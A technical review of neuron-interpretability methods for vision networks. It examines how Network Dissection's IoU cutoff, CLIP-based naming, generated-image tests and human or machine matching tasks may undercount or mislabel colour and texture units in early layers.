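Every pixel in Broden has exactly one of eleven colour names, so a colour covers 9.1% of the pixels on average. A unit for a colour with that coverage needs a precision of 74% to exceed the cutoff of 0.04, while a unit for an object that covers 0.5% of the pixels needs 8%. A colour that covers 12.5% or more of the pixels can't have any detectors, because even a perfect unit would not exceed the cutoff.

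The eleven colours are unlikely to have equal shares, since black, grey and brown probably cover much more of a typical photograph than pink or yellow. If yellow covered 3% of the pixels, a perfect yellow unit could reach an IoU of 0.17, and a unit with 27% precision would pass. The ceiling is therefore most serious for the most common colours. Very rare concepts also have a ceiling, because the unit marks more pixels than the concept covers. A concept that covers less than 0.02% of the pixels can't pass the cutoff either.

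A low-level unit affected by the ceiling may also receive a high-level name. Suppose that brown covers 20% of the pixels and tables cover 1%, and that a unit marks only brown pixels. Its IoU with "brown" is 0.025. If 15% of its active region happens to be on tables, its overlap with "table" is 0.075% of all pixels and the IoU is

0.00075 / (0.005 + 0.01 − 0.00075) = 0.053

The program would label the unit a table detector, although 85% of its active region is on other things and all of it is brown. In an early layer, such errors would make the program count too few colour detectors and too many object detectors.

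### Why textures have more room than colours

The rule about categories raises the maximum score for textures. All Broden images have colour labels, so the sums for a colour include the whole dataset, but the sums for a texture include only the texture images, roughly a tenth of Broden. With 47 textures, each covers about 2.1% of the pixels in those images.

If a unit marks 0.5% of the pixels in the texture images, as it does in the dataset as a whole, its IoU with an average texture can reach about 0.23. A texture unit will probably mark more than 0.5%, because these images are full of textures. If it marks 2.1%, the share an average texture covers, the maximum IoU is 1. Even if its entire active region were in texture images, it would mark about 5% of their pixels and could reach an IoU of roughly 0.4.

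Whole-image labels still lower the scores of texture units, but an average texture leaves at least four times as much room for a high score as an average colour. A layer with equal numbers of accurate colour and texture units could therefore appear to contain mostly texture detectors.

### What happens with a looser activation threshold

If the ceiling matters in practice, units allowed to mark more pixels should match large, common concepts more often. Zhou and colleagues tried this in the fifth layer of AlexNet by varying the share of pixels marked from 0.25% to 4%. With looser thresholds, more units matched colours, textures and large regions. One unit that matched paintings at 0.5% and another that matched horses both matched "brown" at a looser threshold.

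Zhou and colleagues chose a 0.5% threshold to find the specific concepts that units respond to. This makes sense in a late layer, where "horse" is a more informative label for a unit than "brown". In an early layer, "brown" may be the correct label, and the same threshold makes it less likely to be chosen.

But loosening the threshold for every unit creates another problem, because large regions overlap by chance. A unit that marked 5% of the pixels at random would have an IoU of 0.042 with a colour that covers 20%, enough to count as a detector. If it marked the usual 0.5%, it would score 0.005.

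Other counts also suggest that Network Dissection finds too few colour units. When Dong and colleagues applied it in 2019 to the last convolutional layers of three ImageNet-trained networks, it found one colour detector in AlexNet (0.4% of units), one in VGG-16 (0.2%) and none in ResNet-18. By contrast, people confirmed 12 colour units in the fifth layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, and Rafegas and colleagues classed about 20% of the fifth-layer units in VGG-M as colour-selective.

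These figures come from different networks and use different definitions of a colour unit. A unit for red mushrooms, for example, is colour-selective but might match an object concept better than a colour concept. The ceiling would produce a gap in this direction, but the figures don't show how much of the gap it causes.

### Both scores on the same layers

Dong and colleagues also calculated the ImageNet-based consistency score for the same layers, before and after adversarial training. Their results for ordinary images allow a direct comparison of the two methods:

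| Network | Mean consistency score | Texture detectors | Object detectors | Units matching any concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.0162 | 13.3% | 17.2% | 38.7% |
| AlexNet, adversarial training | 0.0161 | 20.7% | 16.4% | 42.2% |
| VGG-16 | 0.0296 | 11.9% | 34.6% | 62.4% |
| VGG-16, adversarial training | 0.0287 | 18.0% | 30.9% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.0261 | 12.7% | 33.8% | 57.5% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 0.0251 | 21.3% | 33.8% | 69.8% |

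(The last column adds up the six categories.)

The share of texture detectors rose by six to nine percentage points in every network, while the mean consistency score fell slightly. The contrast is clearest in ResNet-18, where the share of units matching any concept rose by 12 percentage points and the consistency score fell by about 4%. Someone who saw only the consistency scores would conclude that little had changed and miss the new texture detectors.

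The two methods are harder to reconcile for adversarial images. Before adversarial training, replacing ordinary Broden images with adversarial ones reduced the share of object detectors in ResNet-18 from 33.8% to 6.1%, and the share of texture detectors from 12.7% to 4.3%. After adversarial training, the share of texture detectors on adversarial images was 15.0%, but the share of object detectors was still only 6.8%.

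This makes the rise in its mean consistency score on adversarial images surprising, because new texture detectors should do little to raise a score based on object classes. Some units may have become more consistent with related classes without matching a Broden object closely enough to pass the cutoff. The mismatch could also come from the attacks, since Dong and colleagues used a one-step attack on ImageNet images and an iterative one on Broden images.

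### Whether 0.04 is too low

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) calls the 0.04 cutoff "surprisingly low" and objects that Bau and colleagues don't explain it. He notes that the best example units have an IoU of about 0.3. Even in ResNet, only a small fraction of units pass the cutoff, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any unit. Up to 37 units match the single concept "airplane". He concludes that the evidence that units represent human concepts is weak.

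Bau and colleagues argued that the exact cutoff doesn't affect their conclusions, because a different cutoff changes the number of detectors in every network but not the order of the networks. This is a reasonable defence of their comparison between networks, but it can't hold in general for comparisons between categories, because each category has a different ceiling. At a cutoff of 0.06, a colour with an average share of the pixels could not have any detectors, while an object that covered 0.5% of the pixels still could. Layers contain different mixes of categories, so changing the cutoff could also change the order of the layers.

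The ceiling also affects how to interpret low IoU values. A unit can't score above 0.25 on a concept that covers 2% of the pixels, so an IoU of 0.04 is about a sixth of the maximum and roughly ten times what an unrelated unit would score. No unit can reach an IoU of 0.3 on a concept that covers more than 1.7% of the pixels. The best units are therefore better detectors than Freiesleben's description of a 30% match suggests.

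But his objection is strong for rarer concepts. If an object covers 0.5% of the pixels, a unit can pass the cutoff even though 92% of its active region is outside the object, and few people would call such a unit a detector. The cutoff is too lenient for some objects and too strict for common colours, and no single value would correct both.

Freiesleben also argues that a match isn't enough to show that a unit represents a concept, because the network may not use the unit for that purpose. In his account of follow-up work by Zhou and others, removing a unit reduced performance on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in an extreme case. Network Dissection measures only where a unit is active, so researchers must switch units off in separate experiments to answer this objection.

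Later studies have often kept the original settings. Ramaswamy and colleagues, for example, used the 0.04 cutoff in 2022. Others keep the 0.5% activation threshold but compare average IoU instead of counting detectors, which avoids the cutoff but not the ceiling.

### Combining concepts

A low IoU can also mean that no single concept describes the unit. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) therefore matched units with combinations of concepts joined by AND, OR and NOT. They examined the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, using 1,105 concepts from Broden's ADE images.

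Trying every possible formula would take too long, so their program starts with the ten single concepts that have the highest IoU. It combines each of these with other concepts, keeps the ten best combinations, and repeats the process until the formulas contain up to ten concepts. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) describes a faster version, which first estimates the IoU of each new formula and skips those whose estimates are too low.

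In the study by Mu and Andreas, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. For one unit, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula that also included baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields, raised this to 0.17. The unit probably detects sports grounds in general, for which Broden has no single label.

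As with any longer list of concepts, some increase is inevitable. Mu and Andreas therefore inspected a random sample of 128 units and their formulas. They judged that 88 units, or 69%, had learned a meaningful combination, while the other 31% were polysemantic. The 88 meaningful units fell into three groups:

- 50 units had formulas made of related words, such as names for different kinds of tower.
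- 28 units had formulas whose words were unrelated but whose images shared a visual pattern.
- 10 units detected a more specific version of a Broden concept, such as water that isn't blue.

Counting the 28 units in the middle group as object detectors would exaggerate the difference between early and late layers. For example, one unit had the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and Mu and Andreas concluded that it detects vertical rails, which Broden doesn't label. All three terms name high-level concepts, but vertical rails are a much simpler pattern. If the sample is representative, about a fifth of the units in this late layer detect a visual pattern that Broden's labels can capture only as a list of unrelated things.

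Formulas do not remove the IoU ceiling, and AND can make it more misleading. A perfect brown unit can score higher with "brown AND table" than with "brown" because the share of pixels covered by brown tables is closer to 0.5%. The unit would then seem specific to tables, although it responds to brown things in general. Mu and Andreas tested only a late layer in their vision network and left earlier layers for future work.

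*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) changes the active region as well as the descriptions. It computes IoU for pixels whose activation lies between two chosen values, so weaker activations can have their own explanation. This could help with colour units, because if a range of activations covers 9% of the pixels, a colour that also covers 9% can in principle reach an IoU of 1. But chance overlap is also higher for such a large region, so the 0.04 cutoff would no longer be suitable.

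All these methods need images in which someone has marked the region of each concept. *CoSy* (2024) notes this limitation for Network Dissection and Mu and Andreas's search, and adds that the search applies mainly to convolutional units.

### How well the alternative scores work

Precision is the simplest alternative to IoU, and a perfect colour unit has a precision of 1 however common its colour is. But precision favours descriptions that are too general. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with a unit that responds only to pets and a set of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Every image that activates the unit shows an animal, so its precision is 1 for both "animal" and "pet". Its IoU is 1 for "pet" but 0.5 for "animal".

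(Oikarinen and colleagues call this measure "recall", because they treat the concept as a prediction of when the unit will be active. What they call "precision" is the share of the concept's images that activate the unit, and it favours descriptions that are too specific. In the example, it gives "dog" and "cat" the same perfect score as "pet".)

They turned this example into two tests of 18 scores. The first test removed half of a concept's labels at random, and the second doubled the number of labels by adding the concept's label to random inputs. A good score should fall in both cases, because the altered labels describe the unit less well. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001 for more than 90% of the units in every version of the tests. These versions covered vision and language networks, as well as simulated units that matched their concepts perfectly.

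Five scores passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision–recall curve. Adding labels never lowered precision, in the sense used here, so it failed the second test completely. AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, also failed. It favoured descriptions that were too general when measured from concept to unit, and too specific when measured from unit to concept. Most failures involved rare concepts, for which almost all the inputs are negative and a few wrong labels hardly change the result.

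IoU's success in these tests doesn't answer the problem with colours. A simulated unit that matches its concept perfectly is active on exactly as many inputs as the concept covers, so there is no ceiling. With Network Dissection's fixed threshold, a perfect unit for a colour that covers 20% of the pixels scores 0.025. If we remove half of the colour's labels at random, the score becomes

0.0025 / (0.005 + 0.1 − 0.0025) = 0.0244

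The fall is only 0.0006, too small to pass the test. IoU therefore works well when the active share roughly matches the concept's share, but poorly for common colours when every unit marks 0.5%.

In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose correct concepts they already knew, such as those in the final layers of classifiers. They measured how reliably each score ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, with 1 being perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87 and the area under the precision–recall curve at 0.84. IoU and the F1-score both reached 0.81, AUC 0.77 and precision 0.67. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that IoU does worse than correlation because it treats each activation as either on or off, and no single threshold suits every unit.

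Correlation uses the activations themselves, so it avoids the fixed threshold. This makes it a promising score for colour units, but testing it on final-layer units can't show how well it works for colours, because those units' concepts are classes. Cosine similarity has a further weakness, since its value depends heavily on a unit's average activation.

### Choosing a score for every layer

One way to keep IoU is to set a separate activation threshold for each concept, so that the unit marks the same share of pixels as the concept covers. The maximum IoU is then 1 for every concept. But a unit unrelated to a colour of average coverage would score 0.048 by chance, so the cutoff would have to rise above 0.04 and differ between concepts.

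Another option is to correct precision for chance. An unrelated unit has a precision of f, because that is the share of all pixels that show the concept. The corrected value is

(p − f) / (1 − f)

which is 0 for an unrelated unit and 1 for a perfect one. The table compares this value with IoU for four hypothetical units that each mark 0.5% of the pixels:

| Unit | IoU | IoU as a share of its ceiling | Precision | Corrected precision |
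|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, for a colour covering 20% | 0.025 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Perfect, for a colour covering 9.1% | 0.055 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Poor, for an object covering 0.5% | 0.053 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Unrelated to a colour covering 20% | 0.005 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Under IoU, the perfect unit for an average colour scores almost the same as the poor object unit, and the perfect unit for a common colour scores lower than both. Dividing by the ceiling corrects this but gives the unrelated unit a fairly high score. Corrected precision gives sensible scores for all four units.

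Corrected precision still favours general descriptions, so it is a poor way to choose between "dog" and "animal". This matters less for colours, because each pixel has only one colour name and no colour includes another. A researcher could use IoU or correlation to choose among objects, and corrected precision to check whether a unit also responds to a single colour. A unit in a late layer that detects oranges would pass both checks, so the results should list the colour and the object separately. The same checks should apply in every layer, because testing only the early units for colour would bias the comparison between layers.

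## How to describe early-layer units in words

Network Dissection can name a unit only with a concept that someone has marked in the images. Newer methods don't need annotated images. They use models trained on captioned photographs to name each unit, either from a list of words or without a fixed list, and the names can range from "yellow" to "snorkeling".

However, the list of candidate words, the model that ranks them, and the images the model receives can each reintroduce a bias towards object classes.

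### How CLIP-Dissect chooses a word

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, use CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. Training makes their outputs similar for a photograph and its own caption, and less similar for a photograph and other captions. The method has three steps:

1. Use CLIP to score how well each of the 20,000 most common English words fits each photograph in a large set.
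2. Run the same photographs through the network under study and record the mean of the unit's activation map for each one.
3. Choose the word that best fits the photographs that activate the unit most.

For step 3, let p(t | x_i) be the probability that CLIP assigns to word t for the photograph ranked i, when it has to choose among all the words. The fit of the word to unit u is a product over the unit's top 100 photographs:

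F(t, u) = Π_i [1 − w_i + w_i · p(t | x_i)]

The weight w_i falls from 0.998 for the first photograph to 0.97 for the hundredth. The word's score is then

score(t, u) = log F(t, u) − log (mean of F(t, v) over all units v in the layer)

The second term penalises words that fit every unit, but it can also penalise a correct colour name. Suppose a layer has 64 units, "blue" fits eight of them equally well, and "underwater" fits only two of those eight. For these two units, "blue" scores log(64/8) = 2.1 and "underwater" scores log(64/2) = 3.5. The method would choose "underwater" even if "blue" fitted the photographs better.

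Oikarinen and Weng preferred this score because it did best in the final layer of a ResNet-50, where the correct name for each unit is its ImageNet class. With the class names as candidates, it named 95.0% of the units correctly, compared with 15.9% for cosine similarity. This is strong evidence that the method can name object classes, but it doesn't show how well the method names colours.

### What the method returns for early units

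Oikarinen and Weng show three units in the first layer of a ResNet-152 for which the method found the right colour. It also found that a unit in the next block responds to text. But it gave the label "underwater" to a unit that probably detects blue, a mistake that human annotators also made, and "zebra" to one that probably detects stripes. It missed the concept entirely for a unit that responds to white backgrounds.

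The first block of a ResNet-50 gave similar results. Correct names included "green", "purple", "orange" and "stripes", but four units received the name "snorkeling". MILAN, a captioning model trained on people's descriptions of image regions, described two of these four as responding to fluorescent blue and green objects.

The same vocabulary supplied "stripes" for other units, so a missing word can't explain the "zebra" error. CLIP's training is a more likely cause, since people who caption a photograph of a zebra probably mention the animal more often than its stripes.

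CLIP encodes the whole photograph, and Oikarinen and Weng's method reduces a unit's activation map to one number, which discards the location of the activity. If a teapot appears on a white background, the method can't show whether the unit responds to the teapot or the background. They call this loss of location the method's main limitation.

CLIP can even suggest objects that appear in none of the photographs. When Oikarinen and Weng used CIFAR-100, a set of small images without dogs or birds, the method found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units in the final layer. It also named two heron units correctly from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. These associations are useful in the final layer, where the units do detect herons, but they could give an early colour unit the name of a bird.

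People nevertheless rated the names of first-layer units highest. In one test, two evaluators compared each name with the unit's ten most activating images and scored the match as 0, 0.5 or 1. In a larger test, paid workers rated the match from 1 to 5:

| Layer | ResNet-18, two evaluators | ResNet-50, two evaluators | ResNet-18, paid workers | ResNet-50, paid workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.805 | 0.815 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
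| Block 1 | 0.635 | 0.670 | 3.58 | 3.48 |
| Block 2 | 0.635 | 0.550 | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| Block 3 | 0.410 | 0.640 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| Block 4 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 3.71 | 3.50 |

The ResNet-18 was trained on scenes and the ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The paid workers gave randomly chosen words an average rating of 2.61, so the differences between layers are fairly small compared with the possible range.

These ratings can't be used to detect the "underwater" error, because ten photographs of a reef fit "underwater" as well as they fit "blue". Images further down the ranking are more informative. Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from each unit's top 1% and top 5%, and noticed that low-level concepts such as colours stayed more consistent than high-level ones. They point out that the image set contains few examples of each high-level concept, so this doesn't prove that colour units are more selective. But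 the result gives no reason to think that colour units are harder to describe.

### Testing a description with generated images

*CoSy* tests a description on newly generated images instead of asking people to judge existing ones. A text-to-image model generates 50 images from the description, usually prefixed with "realistic photo of a close up of". The researcher runs these images through the network, along with a control set such as the ImageNet validation images, and averages each activation map into one number. If the description is correct, the generated images should activate the unit more than the control images do.

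Two scores measure the difference. AUC is here the chance that a random generated picture activates the unit more than a random control image. The mean activation difference, or MAD, measures the gap in standard deviations:

MAD = (mean for generated pictures − mean for control images) / (standard deviation for control images)

An unrelated description should have an AUC of about 0.5 and a MAD of about 0.

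The paper reports a check of both scores on 50 output-layer units of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. The correct class names had an average AUC of 0.98 and a MAD of 6.46, while random class names had 0.47 and −0.11. Generated pictures also activated these units about as strongly as real photographs of the same class. These checks cover only object classes, which are much easier to draw than an abstract property such as "white areas".

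*CoSy* then compared four naming methods on 50 random units from each of the ResNet-18's four blocks and its output layer:

- CLIP-Dissect
- MILAN
- INVERT, which chooses the dataset label that best separates images that activate the unit from the rest
- FALCON, which matches crops of the top images with captions from the web, and which the paper could apply only to blocks 2 to 4

Scores generally rose with depth for all the methods, more clearly for MAD than for AUC. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT did fairly well throughout, while MILAN and FALCON had AUC values near 0.5. Under FALCON's original rules, only 7 units in block 2, 5 in block 3 and 15 in block 4 count as explainable.

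The paper also shows examples from block 2, with images optimised to activate each unit as strongly as possible. These images contain simple patterns, but most of the names INVERT gave the units describe more complex things. Its candidate names came from the ImageNet labels, so it could hardly have produced simpler ones.

### Whether the units, the words or the pictures are at fault

Some early units are hard to describe because they respond to several patterns, as Gorton found in InceptionV1. But this can't easily explain why scores rise steadily with depth. People rated CLIP-Dissect's names for units in block 1 about as highly as those for later blocks, and rated those for the first convolution highest. The networks were different, so the comparison is rough.

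The generated pictures are probably part of the problem. MILAN often produces descriptions such as "white areas" and "similar patterns", and *CoSy* acknowledges that an image generator may struggle with them. It argues that a good explanation should be easy to understand, so the difficulty is partly due to the description. That is reasonable for "similar patterns". But "white areas" could accurately describe the unit that responds to white backgrounds and still score badly if the generator drew a white object in a dark room.

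The control images cause another problem, because many of them contain the same low-level concept as the generated pictures. Suppose that a unit is about equally active for every image that contains its concept and inactive for all others, and that a share c of the control images contains the concept. When a generated picture meets one of those control images, either is equally likely to have the higher activation. The best possible scores are then

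AUC = 1 − c/2 and MAD = √((1 − c)/c)

| Share of control images with the concept | AUC | MAD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (one ImageNet class) | 1.00 | 31.6 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| 94% (the average colour in Broden) | 0.53 | 0.3 |

The correct description of a unit that perfectly detects a common colour could therefore score almost as low as a random description. The effect is weaker in practice because a real yellow unit should respond more to a close-up filled with yellow than to a photograph with a small yellow sign. Still, MAD falls much faster than AUC in this example, as it did in the early layers of the ResNet-18. Common concepts could explain part of that decline even if every description were correct.

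The vocabulary is clearly a problem when it contains only object classes, as it did for INVERT. But adding low-level words may not be enough. Oikarinen and Weng's word list contained "stripes", yet their method chose "zebra" for a unit that probably detects stripes.

### Searching from ImageNet class names

A method can also generate its own candidate names. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) starts with the 1,000 ImageNet class names, ranks them by how strongly photographs of each class activate the unit, and keeps the top five plus five chosen at random. A language model then uses these names and their scores to generate a new name. An image generator produces five pictures of it, and the unit's mean activation for those pictures becomes the new name's score. After ten rounds, the language model generates a summary of the best names, and the method returns the name with the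 highest score.

For one late unit in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the search began with "pool table" (score 0.88) and "dumbbell" (0.72). In the third round the language model generated "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. "Flat surface" scored only 0.11, so the unit doesn't seem to respond to large plain areas in general.

The starting names influence the final ones. In the late layers, only about 25% of units got their final name from the language model, and the rest kept the name of an ImageNet class. Zaigrajew and colleagues partly blame unrelated starting classes for one failed search, which ended at "graduation attire". They also concede that their method may sometimes do worse in early layers than methods with a low-level vocabulary.

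Even so, it was the only method they tested with an average AUC above 0.8 in every layer, including the first block. They conclude that repeated refinement compensates for the poor starting names. This is plausible because the language model can identify what the best names have in common. One example in its instructions generalizes "grass", "crocodile" and "bushes" to "green texture".

A high AUC doesn't show that a name is at the right level, because the name of an object that usually has a certain colour can score as well as the name of the colour. For one unit in the last block of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the two best names from the search were "cab" and "rapeseed", while CLIP-Dissect returned "yellow" and INVERT returned "bus". Taxis, buses and fields of rapeseed are often yellow, so the colour probably explains all four names. Yet "bus" had an AUC of 0.86, slightly higher than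 the 0.84 for "yellow", and "cab" had only 0.57.

The AUC values may also favour this method because the search and the test use the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues used a different generator for the search, the average AUC in the late layers fell from 0.95 to 0.93, which was still better than the other methods.

### Whether to crop the images

Cropping seems an obvious remedy for early units because it removes the parts of a photograph that they can't respond to. Describe-and-Dissect (2025) uses crops. An image-captioning model describes the most active regions, and a language model summarises the captions into candidate names. An image generator then draws the candidates so that the method can select the best name.

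This method did poorly in the AUC tests by Zaigrajew and colleagues, including those on early layers. They suggest that crops mislead the captioning model and produce vague names such as "various perched creatures", and they doubt that cropping helps, even in lower layers.

Their other results make this conclusion less certain. They also used an image–text model to score how well each name fits every image in a dataset, then measured the correlation between these scores and the unit's activations. This test requires no generated pictures. The table gives averages for the late layers of their four convolutional networks:

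| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 4.5 | 0.056 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.89 | 3.6 | 0.032 |
| INVERT | 0.84 | 2.2 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.83 | 2.8 | 0.058 |

Describe-and-Dissect has the lowest AUC but the highest correlation, although its lead over LINE is negligible and all the correlations are small. Broad names may do better on correlation because it covers the whole dataset, while a narrow name can get a high AUC if its pictures all activate the unit strongly. The methods also differ in much more than cropping. A fair test of cropping would run one method on the same early units with and without crops.

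### Choosing the words, crops and tests

Researchers who use CLIP-Dissect should add words and short phrases for colours, textures and patterns to the concept list, such as "horizontal lines", "fine mesh" and "white background". The method accepts any text, so they only need to edit the list. They should use the same list for every layer and report the five best names for each unit instead of one. The names "underwater", "snorkeling", "blue" and "turquoise" together make the common property much easier to see than "underwater" alone.

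Crops should match the unit's receptive field, and showing each crop beside the full photograph with the region marked helps. In the first layer, a crop may be only 7 pixels wide, which is probably too small for a captioning model to describe. A program can instead measure the crop's colour and orientation directly, much as Rafegas and colleagues did for colour.

The test images should separate the property from the objects that usually have it. For a unit named "lemon", a researcher could generate yellow lemons, green lemons, yellow buses and blue buses. A unit that detects yellow should respond to the yellow lemons and yellow buses, while one that detects lemons should respond to lemons of either colour. Plain patches of yellow would show whether the unit responds to the colour without an object. The control images should contain as little yellow as possible, because yellow in the controls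 would limit how high AUC and MAD can be.

Computing time may limit how many units a researcher can check in this way. CLIP-Dissect named the units of five ResNet-50 layers in less than four minutes. The search by Zaigrajew and colleagues took more than eight minutes per unit for a ResNet-18, or about nine hours for a first layer with 64 units. A practical compromise is to name every unit with CLIP-Dissect, then test a random sample of units from each layer with new images.

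## How to check whether a difference between layers is real

Measures based on labels generally give late layers higher scores. Early units may be harder to interpret, for example because more of them respond to mixtures of concepts, or the measures may not capture what these units detect. One way to find out is to have people judge how interpretable the same units are.

### Human ratings of the same units

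Bau and colleagues compared Network Dissection's labels with human-written descriptions for every convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet. They kept only the units for which raters had confirmed the human description. Another group of raters then looked at 15 images for each unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and decided whether a given phrase described most of the regions. The raters did not know whether a phrase came from a person or from the program.

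| Layer | Units with a confirmed description | Human descriptions accepted | Program's labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

Between the first and fifth layers, acceptance rises by 34 percentage points for the program's labels but by only 9 for the human descriptions. Both figures cover the same units, so most of the program's gap must come from the program or from Broden. The human gap could be due to chance, because the first layer has few units. If we treat the units as random samples, the 95% confidence interval is about −2 to 19 points for the human gap and 20 to 48 for the program's.

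However, these percentages leave out units without a confirmed description, which are more common in the first layer. Human descriptions passed both checks for 49% of all units in the first layer and 69% in the fifth, a gap of 20 points. The program's labels were accepted for 22% of all units in the first layer and 54% in the fifth, a gap of 32 points. By this count, people also find early units harder to describe, but the difference between layers is larger with the program's labels.

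Zhou and colleagues break down the acceptance rates by type of concept:

| Type of unit | Layer 1, human | Layer 1, program | Layer 5, human | Layer 5, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 92% | 44% | 100% | 67% |
| Texture | 68% | 26% | 96% | 39% |
| Object | 50% | 0% | 90% | 75% |

(The first layer has only two object units.)

The clearest evidence against the program comes from the texture units in the fifth layer. Raters accepted 96% of the human descriptions of these units but only 39% of the program's labels for them. Depth can't explain this difference, because the units are all in the same layer.

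Part of the program's gap between layers comes from the different mix of concepts in each layer. If the program had labelled each type of concept as well in the first layer as in the fifth, raters would have accepted about 58% of its first-layer labels instead of 37%. The other 13 points of the gap would remain because the first layer has more colours and textures, which the program labels less well.

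Textures are also the main reason people described first-layer units less successfully than fifth-layer units. People described first-layer colours about as successfully as fifth-layer units in general. If they had described first-layer textures as well as fifth-layer textures, the first layer's total would have been about 92%, slightly above the fifth's.

Bau and colleagues suggest that people are better at recognising and agreeing on objects and parts than on shapes and textures. But that can't be the whole explanation, since people had little trouble with textures in the fifth layer. Many first-layer patterns have no everyday name, so a test that requires people to describe them may understate how consistent the first-layer units are.

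### Matching images without naming them

People can judge whether images belong together without naming what they share. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used such judgments to test 767 units from nine networks. For each unit, a participant saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. The participant chose which of two new images, one from each extreme, matched the strongly activating set. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

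About 30 people judged each unit, and on average they chose correctly around 80% of the time. For most of the networks, including the typical ImageNet classifier, a layer's position did not predict its score well. The two exceptions were networks trained with CLIP's method on 400 million captioned images, whose later layers scored clearly higher. But Zimmermann and colleagues left out the first convolutional layers because researchers can inspect those filters directly, so the study does not cover the layers where label-based scores are most doubtful.

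The 80% average also depends on using extreme images. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers took the new images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. People had learned what drives a unit's strongest responses but could not predict its behaviour in general.

Testing every layer in this way would be expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a model of image similarity called DreamSim. Let q⁺ and q⁻ be the new images that activate the unit strongly and weakly, and let E⁺ and E⁻ be the two reference sets. If s(q, E) is the average similarity of image q to the images in E, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

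p = σ( α · { [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)] } )

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The difference in braces is large when q⁺ resembles the strongly activating images more than q⁻ does. The constant α sets how confident the model is, and the researchers fitted it to human results for 5% of the units. A unit's *machine score* is the average of p over 20 such choices.

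The machine score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy for individual units, close to the limit of about 0.82 set by random variation in the human answers. The score also predicted human accuracy on units that nobody had tested before. For two networks, the researchers selected the 42 units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest, and new participants did much better on the high-scoring ones.

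They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. On average, the score starts high in the earliest layers tested, falls over the first fifth of the network, then rises steadily until it drops again in the last tenth. The hardest units are therefore somewhat above the earliest layers. Class selectivity in VGG-M, by contrast, is almost zero in the first two layers and rises from there.

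The correlation between depth and the machine score was 0.85 for convolutional and linear layers, but it was calculated from the averages of 30 groups of layers, each containing a huge number of units. A small trend can look very regular in such averages and still be hard to see in 84 units from one network, so the correlation need not contradict the human study. Width may also explain part of the correlation, because wider layers scored higher and convolutional networks usually have more units in later layers.

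### What the matching task can miss

When a unit responds to a class-specific pattern, participants can match its images by recognizing the class without noticing the pattern. If a unit detects fish scales, for example, its strongest images will show fish and its weakest may show dogs, so a participant can choose the new picture of a fish without noticing the scales. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) call this a semantic confound in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. It should raise scores mainly in late layers, where class-specific units are more common.

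To reduce the problem, Colin and colleagues looked for weakly activating images with the same ImageNet labels as the strongly activating ones, using broader WordNet categories where necessary. Participants then answered 76.2% of trials correctly for ResNet50 units and 77.1% for VGG16 units. The correlation between depth and accuracy was 0.09 for the ResNet50 and 0.24 for the VGG16, and neither was significant after correction for multiple tests. Colin and colleagues examined the trials by hand and concluded that the control had only partly worked.

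Early units can also be easy to interpret without having learned anything. An untrained ResNet-50 already had a machine score well above chance, and judging by the images, many of its units seemed to depend on colour. People can match two mostly blue photographs even if the filters that respond to them are random. A high score in an early layer therefore shows that the unit's strongest images share a visible property, but not that training created a useful detector for it.

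Polysemantic units can pass the task too. If the nine strongly activating images show five dogs and four cars, a participant will probably still match a new picture of a dog to them. An average over pairs of images would reveal the mixture more easily, because only 16 of the 36 possible pairs show the same subject.

### Whether similarity models favour objects

Any automatic version of these tests needs a definition of similarity, and that definition can bring back the problem with ImageNet labels. According to *Not Every Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2024), DreamSim combines the outputs of CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO, and is tuned to match human judgements about generated images. CLIP and OpenCLIP learned from captions, which usually mention objects. Such a model might rate two differently coloured birds as more similar than a banana and a school bus, which are both yellow.

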